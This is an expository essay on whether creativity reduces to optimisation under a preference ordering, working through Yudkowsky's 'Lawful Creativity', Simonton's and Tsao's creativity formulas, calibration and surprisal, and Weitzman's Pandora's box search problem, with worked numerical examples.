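# Whether creativity reduces to optimisation under a preference ordering over solutions

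## The claim and the motor car example

Creativity is the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new and valuable, whether they are proofs, poems, engines or jokes. Many thinkers have held that this ability cannot be reduced to rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), Plato had Socrates say that great poets write in a kind of divine madness, and Kant thought that artistic genius follows no rules and cannot be taught. Optimisation, which seems like the opposite, is any process that steers towards candidates ranked high in some ordering, such as an engineer's search through bridge designs for the lightest one that will hold.

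In a short essay from November 2008, *Lawful Creativity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that creativity and optimisation are much closer than they look. He proposed that a creative surprise is an idea that "ranks high in your preference ordering but low in your search ordering", which means roughly that it is very good but you would have taken a long time to get to it. One reader replied that a person who keeps having such surprises searches badly. Another doubted that optimisation captures everything important in creativity, or in intelligence.

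### New, valuable and surprising

Most psychologists require a creative product to be both original and effective. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, note that the article setting out this definition remains the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*. A random string of letters may be original, but it is still worthless. An inventor who unveiled the wheel today would get no credit for it, however well it worked. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adds the example of an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is original but could not fly. He concludes that scores for the two conditions should be multiplied rather than added, so that a zero on either gives a zero overall.

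The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, requires surprise as well, which she thinks comes in three kinds. An idea can surprise people because it is improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It can surprise them because they had never noticed that it fits a familiar style of thinking, much as a driver who leaves the motorway may find a village that was on the map all along. Or it can seem impossible, because the rules of the existing style exclude it and somebody has to change them before anyone can think it. Boden calls this last kind transformational creativity. One of her examples is Schoenberg's atonal music, which dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

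She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, the child has had a creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first.

The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject the value condition. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It fails even by its maker's standards, but they would still call it creative, provided it is new and he produced it in the right way. If they are right, any definition of creativity that includes a preference ordering is wrong. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because an onlooker may be admiring the ingenious parts, each of which does what its maker wanted, even though the whole device fails.

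### Orderings and bits

The solution space of a problem is the set of all candidate answers, good and bad. For the problem of getting people into town, it contains carriages, cars, catapults and an enormous number of heaps of parts that don't move. A preference ordering ranks the candidates by how good they are for whoever wants the solution.

Philosophers and economists usually require such a ranking to be complete and transitive, two properties that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) covers in detail. A ranking is complete if, for any two candidates A and B, the person ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A, or both if she is indifferent. It is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. A ranking with both properties orders the candidates from best to worst, with ties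 allowed, so "ranks high" has a clear meaning.

Real preferences often lack completeness or transitivity. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct, and then her ordering is incomplete. A stamp collector's preferences are intransitive if she prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, a dealer can take her from A to C to B and back to A, and she will have lost thirty cents.

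Circular preferences are a more serious problem for the claim about creativity than incomplete ones. Incompleteness need not matter much, because an inventor who knows that the new engine beats everything else in the shed has no need to rank the rest. In a circle, every option is beaten by another, so none counts as the best. Yudkowsky accepts the consequence in *Optimization* (2008), an essay from the same autumn. He gives the example of a set of gene variants that beat one another in a ring, and grants that nobody can interpret such a system as optimising while it goes round.

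A search ordering is the order in which a searcher would consider the candidates, or the probabilities that produce that order. It is usually implicit. Someone who has lost her keys checks her coat first, then the kitchen table, and eventually the fridge, without ever having written down that order.

Probabilities can also express how surprising an event is. An event with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Surprisal is also the length of the message that reports the event in an efficient code, because such a code uses shorter messages for more common events.

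### A carriage on fire

Yudkowsky starts from the popular idea that creativity means "jumping out of the system", a phrase he takes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. If the best ideas break the rules people least expect them to break, a law of creativity looks hopeless, because it would just be another rule for clever people to break.

His answer begins with a horse-drawn carriage. Someone unhitches the horses, loads the carriage with flammable liquid and lights the liquid. Anyone who knows carriages expects it to burn, so they would be shocked if it drove off at speed with its passengers in comfort. If it exploded instead, lighting the liquid would have broken the same rule against fires inside vehicles, but no one would be impressed, and experienced engineers would say that this is why they use horses.

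To say what separates the two cases, Yudkowsky imagines an engineer from before the combustion engine who happens to know some probability theory. He asks the man to devise a code for describing effective vehicles. The code has short symbols for horses, long ones for flammable fluids, and a general rule that with probability 99.99% a vehicle should not be on fire. A burning vehicle therefore has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and its surprisal is

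−log₂(1/10,000) = log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

Yudkowsky rounds the 13.3 bits up to a 14-bit prefix, which marks the vehicle described in the message as an exception to the rule. Indicating that a vehicle obeys the rule takes only about 0.00014 of a bit. The 13.3 bits encode only the fact that the vehicle is on fire, and describing the cylinders and the fuel takes more bits.

By the same figures, if the engineer sampled designs at random from his own expectations, he would need 10,000 draws on average to reach his first burning vehicle, and nearly all the burning vehicles he sampled would be wrecks. The motor car is in this part of the solution space, to which he assigns little probability. When someone hands him the design, he receives a large amount of useful information at once, which on Yudkowsky's account is the shock of creativity.

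Information alone does not produce the shock. Yudkowsky's comparison is a quantum experiment with a one-in-a-million outcome. Reporting that outcome, if it occurs, takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, which is more information than the engineer gets from learning that his vehicle is on fire. Reporting a particular run of twenty coin flips also takes 20 bits. Nobody admires either result, because neither meets any criterion, whereas the car meets the criterion of getting somewhere.

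### Slow to arrive, or written off

There is an ambiguity in "low in your search ordering". The engineer might never think of a burning vehicle, or he might think of one and dismiss it. Simonton gives each possibility its own number. For any candidate idea, *p* is the probability that the person generates it, *u* is its usefulness, and *v* is how strongly the person expects, before trying it, that it will prove useful. All three lie between 0 and 1, and creativity is approximately

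C = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

If the engineer's values for a working car are *p* = *v* = 0.0001 and *u* = 1, the car scores 0.9998. The answer to a simple multiplication has all three values close to 1 and scores about zero.

The laser shows how *p* and *v* can vary separately. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) recall that after its first demonstration in 1960 people thought of it as an invention that still needed an application. Nobody had to search for the laser by then, but the general opinion of its worth changed over the years before it transformed fibre-optic communication. Tsao and colleagues therefore leave *p* out and define creativity as usefulness multiplied by learning, where learning is the change in belief about how useful the idea is.

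They illustrate this with a treasure in one of six bins. Finding it is useful in any case, but it teaches people almost nothing if the treasure was in the bin where everyone expected it, and overturns what they believed if it was in a bin everyone had written off. The authors call this second combination "implausible utility". They model beliefs about usefulness as a bell curve before the test and a much narrower one after it. The part of the learning that comes from surprise then equals the square of the shift in the average, divided by twice the square of the first curve's width. An idea that beats expectations by three widths therefore contributes nine times as much of this learning as an idea that beats them by one.

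Yudkowsky's wording covers both readings. He describes the car as a design the engineer would have taken a long time to find, and also as one in a region where the engineer expected few good designs. These descriptions agree for a perfectly orderly searcher, who tries first whatever he most expects to work, but people are not so orderly. A good pun may be very slow to arrive (low *p*) yet obviously right the moment somebody makes it (high *v*). Such a pun is barely creative by Simonton's formula, but very creative by Yudkowsky's definition if that refers to order of arrival. Ordinary usage seems to agree with Yudkowsky here.

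### "No optimization without goals"

Yudkowsky thinks the one law creativity cannot break is that it needs a preference ordering over solutions. A car is a better means of travel than a carriage. A virtual office may be better than a car, because people drive to work largely to talk to other people, and they could do that from home. The means changes each time, but some end stays the same. Without an end, every part of the solution space would be as good as any other, so no idea could count as clever.

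But creative engineers do seem to change their goals. Somebody who set out to build a vehicle around horses ends up trying to build one around fire. Yudkowsky replies with a chain of his own intentions: to use horses, to move a vehicle, to reach the supermarket, to buy food, to eat it, to stay alive. He can replace nearly any link. He could walk, or go to a restaurant, or grow vegetables, or even find a way to run his body on electricity. What he refuses to call creative is deciding to prefer starvation, which takes no effort or intelligence and has a result that surprises nobody. He applies the same reasoning to changes in deeper values. The rejection of slavery matters to people because they judge it an improvement, and that judgement needs a standard. (He applies it to modern art too, where he takes the praise of critics to be the unspoken target.)

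This argument works well against the romantic view that creativity means obeying nothing, which was its main target. In *Lawful Intelligence*, a guide to the series of posts that includes the essay, Yudkowsky and Grognor describe even outside-the-box thinking as "essentially lawful". But the argument doesn't show that creativity reduces to optimisation. Even if every creative result meets some standard, that standard may have taken shape along with the work, in which case nothing was steering towards it beforehand. Starvation is also a convenient example, because hardly anyone reconsiders their wish to stay alive while looking for food.

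The definition is also too broad. Suppose a gambler picks Boden's 100-to-1 outsider by sticking a pin in the list of runners. His choice is the best one available and he was very unlikely to make it, but it was not creative. The same is true of someone who finds the treasure in the sixth bin because the other five lids were stuck. Several philosophers would add that a creative thing must come from an agent, since a snowflake can be new and beautiful without being creative. Yudkowsky's wording already excludes snowflakes because it refers to ideas and to searching for them, but it does not exclude the gambler's choice, because using a pin is still a way of searching, though a poor one. His two conditions seem much easier to defend as necessary conditions than as sufficient ones.

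### The readers' replies

One commenter used the author's own definition to object. If you are constantly surprised by solutions that you rank high but would have reached late in your search, the commenter wrote, "that is a problem with your search ordering". And if your search ordering is correct, "creativity is useless".

On one reading, the second remark follows from the definition. If a search ordering matches the preference ordering exactly, the best idea arrives first, no idea can be high on one list and low on the other, and creative surprises never happen. Simonton's formula gives the same result. He calls a search "sighted" when people try ideas because they already know them to be useful, and a fully sighted idea scores zero. He takes this as a description of routine expertise and does not conclude that creativity has no use.

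A correct ordering is a lot to assume, however. Another reader replied sarcastically that optimisation is trivial too, since you need only use the correct search ordering. Someone else asked whether having the correct ordering would amount to already knowing everything. For any hard problem, it nearly would. To rank possible vehicles by merit before anyone had built them, the engineer would have needed most of the metallurgy and fuel chemistry that people later learned by building them. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner similarly argues that a creator who could foresee the output at the start would need no further process to produce it.

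So the complaint has to rely on a weaker sense of "correct", in which an ordering is good or bad relative to what the searcher already knew. An engineer who has many reports of successful fire-driven machines and still puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 has made a mistake, but one who has never heard of such a machine may not have. On this reading, the test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Even a perfectly calibrated searcher meets a one-in-ten-thousand event about once in every ten thousand tries, so the objection depends mostly on the word "constantly".

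A further reply drew a different conclusion from the case of identical orderings. This reader wrote that either the problem is very simple or the searcher has a godlike intellect, in which case none of her solutions will look creative to her but many will look creative to everyone else. In the reader's words, "Creativity is having a good search ordering." This seems to contradict the claim that a correct ordering makes creativity useless because the two readers use the word differently. The other reader means a quality of results, which depends on what somebody expected, while this one means a skill. As that skill improves, the searcher's solutions surprise her less and surprise observers more.

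### Whose surprise?

Simonton gives an example of this. In the 1870s, two inventors independently arrived at the same water wheel for Californian gold mining. Hesse saw it as a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device and did not bother to apply for a patent. Pelton, whose name the wheel bears, had started from somewhere else and was surprised by his key insight, which came from an accident with splashing water. The two wheels were indistinguishable and equally useful, so the difference lay entirely in what each man had expected.

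Surprisal therefore depends on the observer's expectations as well as the design. If an inventor gives an idea one chance in four of succeeding and it does, her surprisal is 2 bits. For a customer who would have given it one chance in 10,000, the surprisal is 13.3 bits. Her surprisal bears on the quality of her search, while his shows only that her expectations were different from his, and perhaps better.

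A preference ordering also belongs to a particular person or group. An accountant's new method of cheating investors ranks high in his ordering and very low in theirs. The investors may still grudgingly call it creative, because they can see that it serves his purposes.

The exchange between Yudkowsky and his readers mixes up three questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether the definition fits creative results. Answering it requires results that people agree are creative, or agree are not, and an estimate of where each stood in both orderings. The second is whether a surprise shows a fault in the search, which depends on what the searcher knew beforehand and how often such surprises came. The third is whether optimisation is an adequate model of the creative process, and of intelligence generally. No definition of creative results can settle that, because a design can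 rank high in somebody's ordering even if the process that produced it was blind, playful or aimed at something else.

The reader who raised this last doubt was thinking of *Finite and Infinite Games*, by the religious scholar James Carse. Carse distinguishes games people play to win from games they play to keep playing, and the reader thought it made no sense to talk of optimising the second kind. Another commenter disagreed, citing childhood experience. Nobody wins at playing house, she wrote, but children can play it better, for instance by sharing and settling quarrels so that everyone enjoys it. Yudkowsky answered that preferences can range over whole histories of the world instead of end states, so one life can rank above another even though neither is heading for a fixed goal.

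This keeps optimisation as a possible account of creativity, but with preferences that broad, nearly any behaviour optimises something, as a commenter on *Optimization* had already complained. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile only when they help you predict what it will do, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others.

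## Searching closed boxes: when a surprise shows a fault in the search

The commenter who blamed constant creative surprises on a bad search ordering made a claim that can be tested with arithmetic, at least in small cases. The test requires an estimate of how much surprise a sensible searcher should expect, and a search simple enough that someone has worked out the best order.

### How much surprise to expect

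*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines probabilities as calibrated on any set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. A gardener who gives each of ten nights a 0.3 chance of frost is calibrated if frost comes on three of them, even though she can't say which three.

Surprises can also be too rare. In Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, a person says "98% probable" a thousand times and is surprised only five times. She should have expected about twenty, so she is poorly calibrated, and 99.5% would have been a better figure. Someone who is almost never surprised may be giving too little weight to what she knows.

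Surprisal makes the check more general. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the average surprisal a person should expect is the entropy of her distribution:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Yudkowsky's example is a lamp that flashes red a quarter of the time, green a quarter of the time and blue the other half. Blue has a surprisal of 1 bit and the other colours have 2 bits each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If an observer's probabilities match the lamp's frequencies, her average surprisal will settle near 1.5 bits. An observer is overconfident if her average surprisal stays well above the entropy of her own distribution, and underconfident if it stays well below.

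The engineer with the burning carriage gave any effective vehicle a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning fuel. The entropy of that belief is about 0.0015 bits per vehicle, or 14.7 bits over 10,000 vehicles, and 13.3 of those bits come from the one vehicle he expects to burn fuel. A calibrated engineer will therefore go a very long time with almost no surprise and then get nearly all of it at once, so a single shock is no evidence against him. If one effective vehicle in a hundred burned fuel instead, his average surprisal would be 0.13 bits, about ninety times what he expected. He would also find out fairly soon, because if 1 in 10,000 were right, the chance of two or more fuel-burning vehicles among the first hundred would be about 1 in 20,000. We can therefore give the commenter's "constantly" a reasonably definite meaning.

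A surprise has to be larger than expected, not just large, to show a fault in the search. Someone guessing which of 1,024 equally likely raffle tickets will win gets 10 bits of surprisal every time, which is exactly the entropy, or expected surprisal, of her guess.

Her case also shows that calibration is a weak test. A uniform guess over *n* options gives a surprisal of log₂ *n* whatever happens, so it always passes. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, someone who says 50–50 gets 1 bit per flip, as expected, while someone who knows the coin averages 0.08 bits. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two weather forecasters in the same way. One says every day that the chance of rain is 50%, and it rains on half the days. The other says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but the first one's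 forecasts are useless because they lack what statisticians call refinement.

A searcher who tries candidates in random order and admits she has no idea which will work is, like the useless forecaster, perfectly calibrated, but her search order is terrible. So calibration can show that a searcher isn't overconfident, but not that she searches well.

### Pandora's boxes

Defining a good search requires specifying what searching costs. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a problem in which a searcher he calls Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely it is to hold each possible prize, but she has to open it to see what is inside. She opens boxes one at a time in any order, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

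Weitzman showed that she can give each box a single number, its reservation price *z*, without looking at the other boxes. Leaving aside delays and interest, *z* is the solution of

cost = E[max(X − *z*, 0)],

where X is the prize in the box and E stands for the average over its possible values. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box will beat a prize of *z*, counting zero whenever it fails to. If Pandora already held a prize worth *z*, opening the box would be only just worth the money. The best policy is to open the box with the highest *z* first and work downwards, stopping once the prize in hand exceeds the *z* of every box still closed.

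Suppose she has two boxes, each of which costs 1 to open. Box A certainly holds 5. Its reservation price satisfies 1 = 5 − *z*, so *z* = 4. Box B holds 20 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty. Its reservation price satisfies 1 = 0.1 × (20 − *z*), so *z* = 10. Under the rule, she opens B first, even though it is probably empty.

- **B first.** One time in ten she finds 20 and stops, with a net gain of 19. Otherwise she opens A as well and nets 5 − 2 = 3. The average is 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.6.
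- **A first.** She has 5 in hand, which is less than B's reservation price of 10, so she goes on to open B. One time in ten she ends up with 20 − 2 = 18, and otherwise with 3. The average is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5.

She gets the same prize in either order. But she always pays for both boxes if she starts with A, while starting with B lets her skip A whenever B's prize is good enough. That saves a cost of 1 in one case out of ten, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.1. The 2023 survey *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* explains, for a similar example, that the riskier box gives the searcher more information about what to do next. If she opened the safe box first, she would open the risky one whatever she found.

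In Weitzman's example, a research department has two ways of making a product more cheaply. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and a four-in-five chance of saving nothing. Interest is 10% per period. A programme that starts with omega is worth 56.3, and one that starts with alpha is worth 55.9. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Weitzman thinks most economists or engineers would nevertheless start with alpha, which is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and is worth 55.5 on its own against omega's 19.7.

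What matters for the order is how good a box might be, because the only reason to open a box now instead of later is that it might end the search. Pandora can ignore how the probability is spread below *z*. If box B held 3 instead of nothing when it failed, its reservation price would still be 10. For a box that holds either a prize R, with probability *p*, or nothing, the formula becomes

*z* = R − cost/*p*.

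Two boxes each cost 1 to open and have an expected net gain of 1. One holds 4 with probability 0.5, so its *z* is 2. The other holds 200 with probability 0.01, so its *z* is 100. Among boxes with the same expected net gain, the one least likely to succeed should be opened first.

Looking for lost keys is different, because the prize is the same wherever they turn up. Under the formula, the searcher should first try the place with the highest chance of success per unit of effort, which is the most likely place if all places take equal effort to search. Inventions differ enormously in what they are worth if they succeed, so this ordering is wrong for them, even though it is how most people picture a sensible search.

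### Tried late, or thought unlikely to work

"Low in your search ordering" can mean tried late or thought unlikely to work, and the two readings can therefore give different orderings even for a perfectly rational searcher. Pandora puts Box B first although she gives it only one chance in ten, and she puts Box A last although she is certain of what it holds.

Over a hundred such searches, Pandora will open B every time and find the 20 about ten times. Each time she finds it, she gets the best prize available from a box she had expected to be empty, with a surprisal of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. These are creative surprises by Yudkowsky's definition, in the sense of being thought unlikely, and they keep happening. Yet her probabilities are exactly right and no other order does better. The commenter's inference would wrongly imply that her search was at fault, so it isn't valid for that sense of the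 phrase.

The complaint is stronger if it means that the surprise came late. If Pandora habitually opened A before B, she would keep finding the 20 in the second box she opened, and someone could fairly tell her to change the order, although she would be losing only 0.1 per search.

Weitzman warns that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If Pandora may open only one box, she should choose A, which nets her 4 for certain, over B, which nets her 1 on average. A deadline can therefore reverse the order, and when it does, she will miss a prize of 20 in B one time in ten without having made a mistake. The rule also assumes that opening one box tells her nothing about the others, but in invention it usually does. The first working petrol engine, for example, raised the odds of success for every other fuel-burning vehicle. Weitzman thinks it plausible that boxes linked in this way should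 be opened earlier, other things being equal, but he found no simple rule for them.

Weitzman's model also gives Pandora a complete list of her boxes from the start, so it doesn't cover an inventor who misses a good idea because it never occurs to her.

### Known to be good and still not proposed

Simonton's formula, C = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), does have such a term: *p*, the probability that the person comes up with the idea. In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), he treats each of the three quantities as either high or low, which gives eight types of idea.

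| Likely to be proposed (*p*) | Useful (*u*) | Usefulness known (*v*) | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | explicit expertise | solving an equation by a standard method |
| low | low | high | implicit expertise | not proposing a perpetual motion machine |
| high | low | high | irrational perseveration | repeating what has already failed |
| low | high | high | irrational suppression | withholding an idea known to be good |
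| high | high | low | lucky guess | betting on one's birth year at roulette and winning |
| high | low | low | problem finding | a trusted theory makes a wrong prediction |
| low | low | low | mind wandering or tinkering | playing around at the piano |
| low | high | low | creative idea | an unexpected discovery that works |

Irrational suppression matters most for the commenter's argument. The person knows that an idea is good but is very unlikely to put it forward, perhaps because of a bias unrelated to its merits. For example, an engineer might know that a rival's valve would fix her pump but not suggest it because she can't stand him. The valve ranks high in her preference ordering but comes very late in her search, if it comes at all. If she eventually proposes it, Yudkowsky's definition, read as order of arrival, makes it a creative surprise. Simonton gives it a creativity of zero,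 because *v* = 1. He points out that without *v*, the third factor, nobody could tell creativity from irrational suppression, which is a good argument for keeping it. Irrational suppression is also the clearest case in which the commenter is right, because the engineer's search ordering was bad by the standard of what she herself knew.

But the formula gives an odd result for Pandora. She tries box B first, so *p* is 1 and finding the 20 has zero creativity. Her find would count as a lucky guess, in the same row of the table as the roulette player, although she chose the box by an optimal rule. Simonton gives no credit for deciding to try a long shot early, which is arguably one of the things creative people do.

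Simonton also assumes that a rational person who knows an idea is good will be likely to propose it. That holds only for ideas she has already thought of. Tsao and colleagues have a separate type for ideas that people overlook but recognise as good as soon as they hear them. One of their examples is the trick attributed to Gauss for adding the numbers from 1 to 100: pairing them from the outside in gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Anyone who can multiply sees at once that this works. A pupil who spends ten minutes adding the numbers one by one hasn't thought of the trick, rather than suppressing it out of bias, but the only row for him in Simonton's table is irrational suppression. An idea that arrives late with a high *v* therefore may or may not point to a fault in the search.

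### How much an idea teaches

The measure that Tsao and colleagues prefer, usefulness times learning, doesn't depend on order. They calculate learning with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory for how far one distribution is from another. If a person's beliefs about an idea's usefulness *x* follow the distribution *f* before the test and *g* after it, then

learning = ∫ *g*(*x*) ln [*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)] d*x*.

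This is zero if the test changes nothing. For two bell curves it has an exact solution. With averages *m*₀ before and *m*₁ after, and widths *s*₀ and *s*₁,

learning = ln(*s*₀/*s*₁) − ½ + [*s*₁² + (*m*₁ − *m*₀)²] / (2*s*₀²).

Suppose engineers expect a new engine to score 2 on a scale of usefulness, with a width of 2, and after testing they estimate its score at 8, with a width of 0.5. Learning is then ln 4 − 0.5 + 36.25/8 ≈ 5.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If they had expected 8 all along, with the same widths, the test would only have narrowed their uncertainty, and learning would have been about 0.9 nats. The two engines are equally useful, but the unexpected one has a creativity of 8 × 5.4 ≈ 43 and the expected one 8 × 0.9 ≈ 7.

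The same measure works for boxes. When Pandora finds 20 in box B, her probability for that result goes from 0.1 to 1, so she learns log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which is again the surprisal. If she finds B empty, she learns 0.15 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of her belief about the box. She learns nothing from opening box A. So she gets credit for box B under Tsao and colleagues' measure even though she tried it first, and I think most people would prefer that result to the one from Simonton's formula.

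Surprise also differs from improbability in that it depends on what the observer learns. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, compares two outputs of a random number generator, 5446322662 and 9999999999. Each has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, or 33 bits of surprisal, but only the row of nines would surprise anyone, because it suggests that the generator is broken. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the generator was stuck on a single digit. After seeing the nines, she should put the odds that it is stuck at about 1,000 to 1, which means she has gained about 20 bits of information about the state of the machine. The other string would have taught her almost nothing about it. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, argue more generally that observations are surprising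 when they undermine a person's existing model and suggest a different cause.

On that view, every real surprise exposes something wrong with a model. This sounds like the commenter's complaint, but a model can be wrong without anyone having been careless with it. The observer had no reason to suspect the generator before she saw the nines, and she changed her mind as soon as she did.

A related difficulty is that any measure that rewards surprise can also reward a person's errors. An engineer who stubbornly gives the motor car one chance in a million gets 20 bits of surprise from it, while a better-informed colleague who gives it one in 10,000 gets 13. The first engineer's stubbornness shouldn't make the car count as more creative. Tsao and colleagues deal with this by measuring the change from the best knowledge available at the time, so that one person's errors don't count.

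### Blind variation and its critics

Simonton calls an idea blind to the extent that its author doesn't know beforehand whether it will be useful. The term comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which are good, test them, and keep the ones that pass. If this is right, some good ideas will come late in any creative search. When twenty ideas come in an order unrelated to their merits, the best is equally likely to be in any position, so half the time it will be among the last ten.

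Critics objected that human creativity is neither random nor Darwinian. Simonton largely accepts this as a criticism of his own earlier work, which called the theory Darwinian and equated "blind" with "random". He now says that neither change was warranted, since Campbell did not even cite Darwin. A systematic sweep through every option is blind if the searcher has no idea which option will work, even though it is not random.

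Others have argued that expertise guides creative people. Simonton replies that these critics often fail to define guidance, or define it in conflicting ways. He measures it as *p* × *u* × *v*, which he calls sightedness. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both sightedness and creativity, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind, though it can't score highly on both measures.

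A more damaging objection is that the theory is true by definition. If an idea must have a low *v* to count as creative, and "blind" means having a low *v*, then every creative idea is blind. Simonton admits that this makes the theory look like a tautology, but he says it still predicts that creative people will produce many ideas they don't use and will sometimes go back to one they had put aside. He finds both in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He would accept that the theory was false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try. He concedes that single cases can't confirm the theory. He also no longer uses an older prediction, that the proportion of successes stays constant however much a person produces, to test it.

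His reply is fair but limited, because it makes the testable part of the theory a claim about how people search, since the formula alone gives no reason to expect that a creator will need many attempts. It is enough for the commenter's argument that blindness comes in degrees and that some of it is unavoidable.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, limit how far a searcher can avoid late arrivals by learning a better general method. Averaged over all possible problems, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well.

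An example with three boxes shows why. Each box holds a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. The first box a searcher opens contains a prize in four of them, whichever box she picks. Any two boxes contain at least one prize in six of them. Using the first result to choose the second box doesn't help, because each unopened box still holds a prize in half of the arrangements that fit that result.

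The equality disappears once some arrangements are impossible. Suppose neighbouring boxes never both hold prizes. Five arrangements remain: no prizes, a prize in any one of the three boxes, or prizes in both end boxes. Each end box now holds a prize in two of the five, and the middle box in only one. A searcher who knows the restriction should start at an end.

Real problems nearly always have some restriction like this. For example, a bridge's weight doesn't change at random when an engineer makes a beam one centimetre thicker. The theorem averages equally over every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern, and this average doesn't show how methods compare on the much smaller set that people actually face. It also counts only how many candidates a method tests, so two methods that tie may differ greatly in how much thinking they require.

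Simonton cites the theorem to support his view that no technique for producing ideas works all the time, so creative people have to try several. The conclusion is sensible, but the theorem supports it only loosely, because a technique could do worse than others on patternless problems and still do better on every problem that matters. The theorem does rule out a search ordering that is correct for every problem. The commenter's "correct" ordering therefore has to be correct for a particular kind of problem, and the searcher needs a way to tell which kind she has.

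### Misused information, missing information and unaffordable computation

A searcher may be surprised because she misused the information she had, because she lacked information, or because she had all the information she needed but not the resources to work out what followed from it.

James Watson's work on DNA may be an example of misuse. He used molecular models to find out how the four bases fit together inside the double helix. According to Simonton, Watson knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so each began with a probability of about 0.25, and success on a given try carried 2 bits of surprisal. He did not use Erwin Chargaff's rules, already published by then, which state that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine. He could have learned a great deal from them about which bases pair up, so some of the surprise was avoidable. The engineer who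 won't mention her rival's valve makes a similar mistake, as does the one who sees fire-driven machines succeed repeatedly and doesn't update his odds.

A gambler at a roulette table is usually surprised because they lack information, not because they are searching badly. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a uniform guess has an entropy of 5.2 bits, and each spin has a surprisal of 5.2 bits. The ball's path can be predicted to some extent, however. Höltgen recalls that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than chance, and used it successfully in casinos in the 1960s. A gambler with their measurements would be less surprised.

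Not knowing what a box contains is a fault if opening it was worth the cost, whatever is inside. Weitzman's rule gives a way to decide whether it was. If Pandora already holds a prize of 12, she is right to leave box B closed, because its reservation price is only 10. That remains true even if somebody later opens it and finds 20. If she holds 5, she is wrong to leave it closed, even if it turns out to be empty.

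Computation causes a different kind of surprise. Somebody who wants to know which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633 needs no more facts about the world, because the number determines the answer. If she tries the primes from 2 upwards, she will reach 89 on her twenty-fourth attempt and find that 89 × 97 = 8,633. An ideal reasoner would have given this answer a probability of 1 from the start. A person who knows only that one of the twenty-four primes below 93 must divide the number can reasonably give each of them some probability. With longer numbers, the work soon becomes too much for anybody to do by hand.

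Even a known miscalibration may take too much computation to correct. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) applied the entropy test to language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing a next word or part of a word. They compared each model's average surprisal on its own text, which is its entropy, with its average surprisal on text by people. The two should match. In models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the entropy was too high, and the gap grew as the text got longer because the models were continuing from their own small errors. Larger models did little better on ordinary prose. One correction would in theory fix the mismatch without making the models any worse at predicting human text, but it requires a sum over every possible text, which no computer could finish. Cao and colleagues also proved that a faster method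 exists, assuming a tool that can predict a text's future entropy, but they call the procedure impractical.

Misusing information is always a fault. Missing information and undone computation are faults only when removing them would have been worth the effort. Otherwise they are a normal part of working on a hard problem. All three can produce the same surprise, but one way to tell them apart is to see what would have reduced it. If an outsider could improve the searcher's probabilities using only her past forecasts and their results, she was misusing the information she had. If a new fact would have helped, she lacked information. If more time would have improved her probabilities without any new facts, she had not done enough computation.

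## A surprising move in Go and what later programs made of it

Board games such as chess and Go are a good place to look for surprises that come from computation alone. The rules define winning and both players can see the whole board, so a player who overlooks a strong move had all the facts needed to find it.

### Playing against a prediction

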